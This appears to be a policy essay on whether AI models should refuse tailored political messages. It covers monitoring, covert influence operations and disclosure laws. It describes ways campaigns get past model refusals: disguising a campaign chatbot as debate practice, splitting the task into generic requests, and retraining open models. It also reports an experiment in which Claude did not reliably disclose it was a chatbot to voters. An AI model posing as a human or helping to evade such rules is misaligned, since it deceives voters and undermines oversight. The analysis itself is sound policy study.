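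OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its Model Spec. When a developer builds a product on one of its models, the model can't detect whether there is a separate user or what that user sees of its answers. OpenAI also instructs its models to treat ambiguous requests as well-intentioned. It treats misuse of an innocent-looking answer as a matter for its terms of use.

A model that strictly followed the 2025 political rule would refuse to tailor the note for anyone, including the nephew. Only the program violates OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging, but the model can't distinguish its request from the nephew's.

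A campaign can also tailor its messages without telling the model anything about the voters. It could ask for one message about hospitals, another about rents and a third about taxes, all for a general audience. The Model Spec permits each of these requests. Ordinary software could then send the hospital message to older voters and the rent message to younger ones.

Tappin and colleagues matched finished advertisements to people in much the same way, so a campaign can use the best-supported method without asking a language model for anything that looks like targeting.

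A campaign's chatbot is easier to recognize, because it needs instructions to support a candidate and the model usually receives these with every conversation. A model trained to refuse such instructions could do so at the start. But the chatbot's developer could describe the conversation as debating practice or a research study, and the model couldn't check whether this was true.

### What monitoring catches

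The company has access to more information than the model does. If one account sends thousands of requests that differ only in the voter's name, age and town, software can detect the pattern. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. OpenAI has similar teams, which can restrict or close accounts, and since February 2024 it has published reports on the misuse they find.

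Monitoring works less well when a campaign asks for only a few generic messages and matches them to voters elsewhere. A vendor with many clients may also mix political requests with commercial ones. The AI company can't see who receives the text once it leaves the company's systems.

The best-known case of enforcement against a campaign tool involved a public chatbot. In January 2024, a political action committee supporting Dean Phillips, a Democratic candidate for president, launched Dean.Bot, which answered voters' questions in his voice. The startup Delphi had built it with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account after the *Washington Post* reported on the committee, and Delphi took the bot down.

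The rule worked in that case, but press coverage helped expose the violation. Journalists would have found it much harder to notice a campaign that used the same technology to write emails. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 election updates describe their monitoring, but neither gives the number of accounts closed for breaking the rules on campaigning or voter targeting. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether such violations are rare or mostly go undetected.

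OpenAI focuses most on covert influence operations, attempts to discourage voting, and deception about the origin of AI content. A domestic campaign that sends truthful, tailored emails under its own name breaks OpenAI's terms but does none of these things. Investigators are also less likely to notice it than a network of fake accounts.

This monitoring doesn't cover campaigns that run a model on their own computers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license, a standard software license that doesn't restrict political use. If such a model refuses political requests, anyone who downloads it can train it to comply, and no company can stop them by closing an account. The midterm texting firms could also run such models, and OpenAI's ban would then not apply to their chatbots.

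## Whether refusing tailored political messages is justified

A rule that some campaigns can evade may still be worth having. Refusing a request is justified if the harm this prevents, allowing for what people could do without the model, is greater than the value of the legitimate work it blocks:

**misusers stopped × harm each would do > honest users blocked × what each would lose**

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for a certain kind of message and 50 of them mean to misuse it. If four-fifths of the misusers would turn to another model, refusing all the requests stops 10 misusers. If none of the 950 honest users can find a substitute, refusing makes sense only if one misuse does more than 95 times the harm of refusing one honest user. If honest users switch as readily as misusers, only 190 of them lose out and the ratio falls to 19, the same as if nobody could switch. Freely available models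 therefore weaken the case for refusing only if misusers are more likely to switch than honest users are.

Refusals probably stop small campaigns more often than well-resourced covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but status reports that the user had it edit suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and ran Chinese models on its own machines. A volunteer for a school board candidate is more likely to give up after a refusal.

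The answer also depends on the request. Consider four that a candidate for Congress might make:

- a leaflet for all voters
- one version of the leaflet for farmers and another for students
- 50,000 messages, each written from one voter's profile
- a chatbot that texts with voters and hides that it is a chatbot

Refusing to write a campaign leaflet is hard to justify. Candidates have always handed out leaflets, anyone can read and answer them, and a person can write one in an afternoon. If the leaflet would contain lies, the model can refuse to write those.

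### The case for refusing anything tailored

Supporters of strict refusal can defend it even if tailoring doesn't work well today. The best estimates come from models released by early 2025, and nobody can measure what a newer model does in a campaign until the election is over. A rule that is too strict is also easier to correct than one that is too loose, because a company can relax its rule later but nobody can rerun the election.

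Defenders of strict refusal can also point to harms that experiments on votes don't measure. Tailoring may invade people's privacy, let a candidate make contradictory promises, and replace a debate that everyone can follow with thousands of private ones. Most people also lose nothing under strict refusal, because few users ever need a political message for a particular kind of voter, and those who do can still get a general one.

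A more persuasive model doesn't necessarily gain more from tailoring, which weakens the argument about capability. If a new model made every message 50 percent more effective and tailoring still added 5 percent, tailoring would win 32 votes instead of 21 in the earlier example of a race with 300,000 voters. The improvement in the generic message would win another 210 votes. For anyone who wants models to refuse because of the votes at stake, generic messages are therefore a bigger concern than tailoring.

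A precautionary rule also needs a way to end. Companies could compare tailored messages with generic ones each time they release a model. Hackenburg and Margetts made this comparison with 8,587 people. A test of that size would cost about $21,000 at the price per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues assume. It would miss a 5 percent gain from tailoring but would probably detect a 70 percent gain.

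### Leaflets for farmers and students

Those who want narrower rules see the second request as ordinary politics. Baiocco makes this case in *Benefits of "Microtargeting"* for the Institute for Free Speech, a group that opposes restrictions on political speech. Baiocco compares a candidate who talks to farmers about farming to one who holds a town hall on a single issue, and argues that a ban on targeting would favor wealthy candidates and incumbents, since newcomers can't afford to advertise to people who aren't interested. Baiocco adds that a ban would discourage campaigns from reaching people who don't speak English.

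Baiocco gives no figures and mostly discusses whom advertisers may reach, not what an AI may write. But the point about language applies directly to AI. The head of Convos told NPR that its chatbot replies within 30 seconds in any language, which few small campaigns could match with volunteers.

The argument that tailoring wins hardly any votes conflicts with another argument for narrower rules, that refusing to tailor messages hurts candidates with little money. If tailoring has so little effect, those candidates lose hardly any votes without it. AI helps them mainly by writing and translating for free. A rule against tailoring can block some of that help, because a leaflet for Vietnamese-speaking shopkeepers is a message for a demographic group.

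Refusing the second request would prevent little harm, because there are only two leaflets and a journalist or an opponent can obtain both and compare them. Telling farmers about crop insurance and students about tuition is a choice of emphasis, but promising farmers a lower fuel tax and students a higher one is deceptive. A model that writes both leaflets in one conversation can detect that conflict. If the candidate could print both versions on the same page without embarrassment, the model has no good reason to refuse.

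### 50,000 messages from individual profiles

The third request raises a privacy problem, because most of these voters never gave the campaign their information for this purpose. If commercial data suggests that a man has a serious illness, a letter to him about hospital waiting times could reveal that guess to whoever opens the mail, even if the guess is wrong or the letter changes no one's vote. Anthropic gave a similar reason for keeping its ban on voter targeting when it relaxed its other political rules, saying it wanted to prohibit activity that is "misleading or invasive".

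A campaign keeps the voter profiles it already has even if an AI tool refuses to write tailored messages, but a tool that uses every purchased fact in its messages gives campaigns a reason to buy more data. The extra data would add little persuasive effect, since Tappin and colleagues found that matching messages on one trait worked as well as matching on several.

A rule against tailoring can also fail to address a larger privacy problem, which is how much campaigns learn about voters through chatbots. According to NPR, the chatbots that texted voters in 2026 recorded what each person wanted from a representative, and campaigns used the answers to shape later messages. A partner at one vendor said some people talk to its chatbot for hours. They may reveal far more than a voter file contains, without knowing that the campaign keeps what they say.

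Contradictory promises are also harder to catch at this scale. A set of 50,000 messages contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and probably nobody in the campaign will read every message, let alone compare them. A model used to write messages that please each voter could commit the candidate to incompatible policies without anyone intending it. Software could search for conflicts, but only the campaign has all the messages. This harm is possible but not yet established. Research on British campaigns cited by Baldwin-Philippi found that their targeted advertisements mostly repeated national themes.

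The loss of a shared debate is the most speculative of these harms. Opponents can't answer arguments they never see, but they have never heard what canvassers say on the doorstep either, so the damage depends on how much of the campaign moves out of public view.

On balance, refusing the third request is justified, mainly on grounds of privacy and accountability. A campaign that sends a few public versions instead loses little, perhaps 5 percent of its messages' effect. Refusing may not prevent much harm either, since determined campaigns can use an open model.

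A rule against tailored political messages should still allow some uses of individual data. A voter who writes to ask about a bus route expects a personal answer, and a reminder that gives each person's polling place is useful and harmless. The company should also enforce the rule on accounts that produce tailored messages in bulk, because a model that refused every personal letter about politics would mostly turn away volunteers and people writing to relatives.

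### A chatbot that hides what it is

Some people would base the rules on deception, scale and disclosure instead of tailoring. Chatbots persuade people with or without personal data, so a ban on tailoring would not cover a persuasive chatbot that has no data on the voter when the conversation starts. A chatbot that poses as a human volunteer deceives everyone it talks to, whether or not it tailors its messages.

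Refusing the fourth request blocks very little legitimate work, because a campaign that wants to answer questions at midnight can use a chatbot that says it is one. Disclosing this seems to make little difference to how persuasive the chatbot is or how many people will talk to it. Posing as a human didn't make Claude more persuasive in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and people in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment were as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a human campaigner.

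Using a chatbot hurts a campaign's reputation, so campaigns still have a reason to hide it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that voters expect social accountability from someone who tries to persuade them. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that campaigns should immediately tell voters that they are talking to a persuasive bot. He thinks a disclaimer makes the practice much better but defeats the purpose of texting voters personally.

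A model can also enforce this rule more easily than a rule against tailoring, because it doesn't need to know who the customer is or how many messages have gone out. It can decline to say yes when a voter sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person. Claude's behavior in the experiment shows that developers can't assume models will do this.

Scale alone is a poor test of whether refusing is justified, since parties have mailed the same leaflet to millions of people for decades. Scale matters when nobody reads the messages before they go out. Disclosure also has limits, because a voter who knows that Katie is a chatbot may still not know whom it works for. Knowing that may matter more, since people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot's purpose.

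The table shows which arguments in this dispute depend on how many votes tailoring wins.

| Argument | Depends on the votes tailoring wins? |
|---|---|
| Future models may tailor much better | Yes |
| Tailoring adds little to a generic message | Yes |
| Poor candidates need the help | Partly, since free writing and translation help them anyway |
| Profiles invade privacy | No |
| Private messages can contradict each other | Partly, since they mislead voters either way but affect the result only if voters act on them |
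| Private messages replace public debate | No, but it depends on how many voters get them |
| Campaigns can use open models | No |
| A hidden chatbot deceives voters | No |

Better experiments could settle the argument about capability, but not those about privacy or deception, which would remain even if tailored messages won no votes.

### The Russian and Iranian operations of October 2026

Covert influence operations give some evidence about whether tailoring or deception does more damage. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 8, 2026) describes two that used ChatGPT. Neither appears to have used profiles of individuals to write its messages.

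The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI rates such operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread, and it put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

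The same people used the same AI for both, so the AI doesn't explain the difference. The false identities got the articles past editors and in front of those outlets' readers. The disinformation researcher Darren Linvill pointed out that AI did help by making the English sound authentic enough to publish. A fluent human translator could have done the same.

The Russian operation reached Category 5, the highest level OpenAI had reported disrupting. Its operators ran a research center in Latin America through a fake persona, "Mia Clark", and paid local researchers who didn't know they were working for Russians. The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI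 didn't see them creating campaign content with it.

In one case the operators said they had emailed schools in Peru, posing as education officials in Lima, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. The choice of Bandera was loosely tailored, because he is a source of tension between Poles and Ukrainians. But it required only a little knowledge of history, not personal data, and the plan depended on impersonating officials.

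But a deceptive campaign may still reach few people. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian-run think tank that claimed to be based in Israel and published copied academic work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that UNICEF denied the think tank's claim, made on its website, that the two were partners. Most of the think tank's posts had few views, and OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3.

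The more successful operations had effective ways to distribute their content. Bot Mutiny reports that of the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got content into real media outlets tended to spread further than those that relied on fake accounts. In OpenAI's February report, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because some of the accounts posting them were more popular. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation but not with getting content in front of people credibly.

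These cases have two weaknesses as evidence. First, OpenAI sees only the operations that use its models and get caught, and a campaign that quietly tailored emails would be hard to notice. Second, the ratings measure how far content spread, not whether anyone believed it. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion is still uncertain. The operators also exaggerated their successes to their bosses.

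Even so, a rule against tailored messages would have done almost nothing to stop either operation. A rule against forging documents would have covered more of what they did, since the Russians used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

### Disclosure laws in California and North Dakota

Governments can also require campaigns to disclose their use of AI instead of relying on companies to refuse tailored political messages. NPR reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in their first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, but the laws are narrower than that description.

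California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and influence a purchase or a vote. A prosecutor would have to show intent to deceive people about both the bot's identity and the message's content. According to the law firm Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots*, the law doesn't require disclosure, but anyone who clearly discloses the bot can't be liable under it. A chatbot that calls itself Katie and accurately describes the candidate's record might therefore be legal.

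The law also covers only automated accounts whose actions are all, or substantially all, the work of software. Campaigns usually have a person send the first text, so they could dispute whether it applies. The California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) would have added duties for anyone whose bot communicates with people autonomously, but a committee held the bill in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

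North Dakota's law took effect that month. It requires a disclosure when political communication uses AI to impersonate a human, according to State and Federal Communications' *North Dakota Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2025). It exempts uses such as correcting grammar, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act mandating disclosure of use of artificial intelligence in political communications*. The law therefore fits the deceptive chatbot reasonably well and does not cover ordinary leaflets. A second law extended the state's ban on false information in political advertisements to text messages, phone calls and social media.

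Neither state's disclosure law addresses privacy or contradictory promises, and both depend on someone noticing the violation. They also don't cover deception with other aims. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a website that used bots with fake bylines to request interviews from real people. The bots sought quotes rather than votes or sales, so California's law probably wouldn't apply.

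Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* finds no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states, so campaigns and AI developers are left with laws written for other problems.

### Europe's limits on targeting

The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It lets online advertisers target people with personal data only if they collected the data from those people and got their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. Advertisers can't profile people using sensitive data such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions, even with consent. The regulation also requires political ads to be labeled and information about who paid for them to be public.

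This fits the privacy argument well because it would restrict advertisements targeted using purchased profiles, but would still let a candidate run one advertisement in a farming magazine and another in a student newspaper.

Meta and Google responded by leaving the market. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributed the decision to "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties". The law was against some uses of data, but Meta's ban also covers generic advertisements, and it extends to social issues as well as elections.

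People disagree about whether the EU or the platforms are to blame. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the platforms would probably have kept carrying political ads if the EU had only required transparency and advertiser verification. In a German commentary, *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, Dachwitz (2026) argues that the companies could have followed the rules and made a calculated decision not to. He thinks politicians should work toward more democratic social media instead of asking when they can advertise again.

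Who Targets Me, which monitors political advertising, also argues that the loss of online political advertisements hurt the center most and probably helped shape the result of the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt. German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75 percent of this, and the Greens for around ten times as much.

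The spending figures show which parties lost advertising, but not whether that advertising had won votes. Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that removing political advertisements changes little, at least in the United States. Germany may be different, but it is inconsistent to claim that targeted advertising persuades almost nobody and also assume that ending it swung an election. The spending figures also complicate Baiocco's prediction that restrictions favor the wealthy, since the parties that had spent the most lost the most advertising.

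The platforms haven't fully enforced their own bans, which puts the greatest burden on the advertisers who obey them. Who Targets Me found that a few hundred advertisements mentioning German parties still ran, though few came from official campaigns. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports the same problem in Ireland, where Meta rejects such advertisements once it learns of them. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systematic enforcement failures during Hungary's election in April 2026.

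The European Commission held a meeting on November 4, 2026 to review how the regulation was working, aiming to make the law clearer and easier to follow, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

### Watching accounts and keeping archives

Monitoring can catch things that no model would refuse. The Russian operators mostly asked ChatGPT to help with reports to their superiors, which is an ordinary office task, but OpenAI learned from those reports what the whole operation was doing. The Chinese user's status reports were similarly revealing. A model that refuses too readily may send such people to systems that nobody monitors.

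But monitoring is slow. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025, 15 months before its report. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, because a company looking for political misuse has to examine the conversations of people who are doing nothing wrong. Companies can reduce that intrusion by looking first for bulk production and fake identities rather than for political opinions.

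Archives are the most direct remedy for contradictory promises, because they let opponents and journalists see what a candidate tells other people. The EU opened a pilot archive for online political ads on October 12, 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that the archive will record who sponsored each ad, how much they spent and where the money came from. Using the pilot is voluntary, and two of the largest sellers of political ads had already left the EU market. Who Targets Me concludes that online campaigns are now harder to scrutinize in Europe than in many other places.

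An archive of advertisements also leaves out the messages AI is most likely to personalize, such as emails, texts and chatbot conversations. Campaigns could add each version of an email to the archive with the names removed, and AI could then search 50,000 versions for conflicting promises, which no journalist could do. Conversations are harder to publish, because what voters say may identify them. A campaign could instead publish its chatbot's instructions, which would show what it told the chatbot to argue and whether it told the chatbot to pose as a person.
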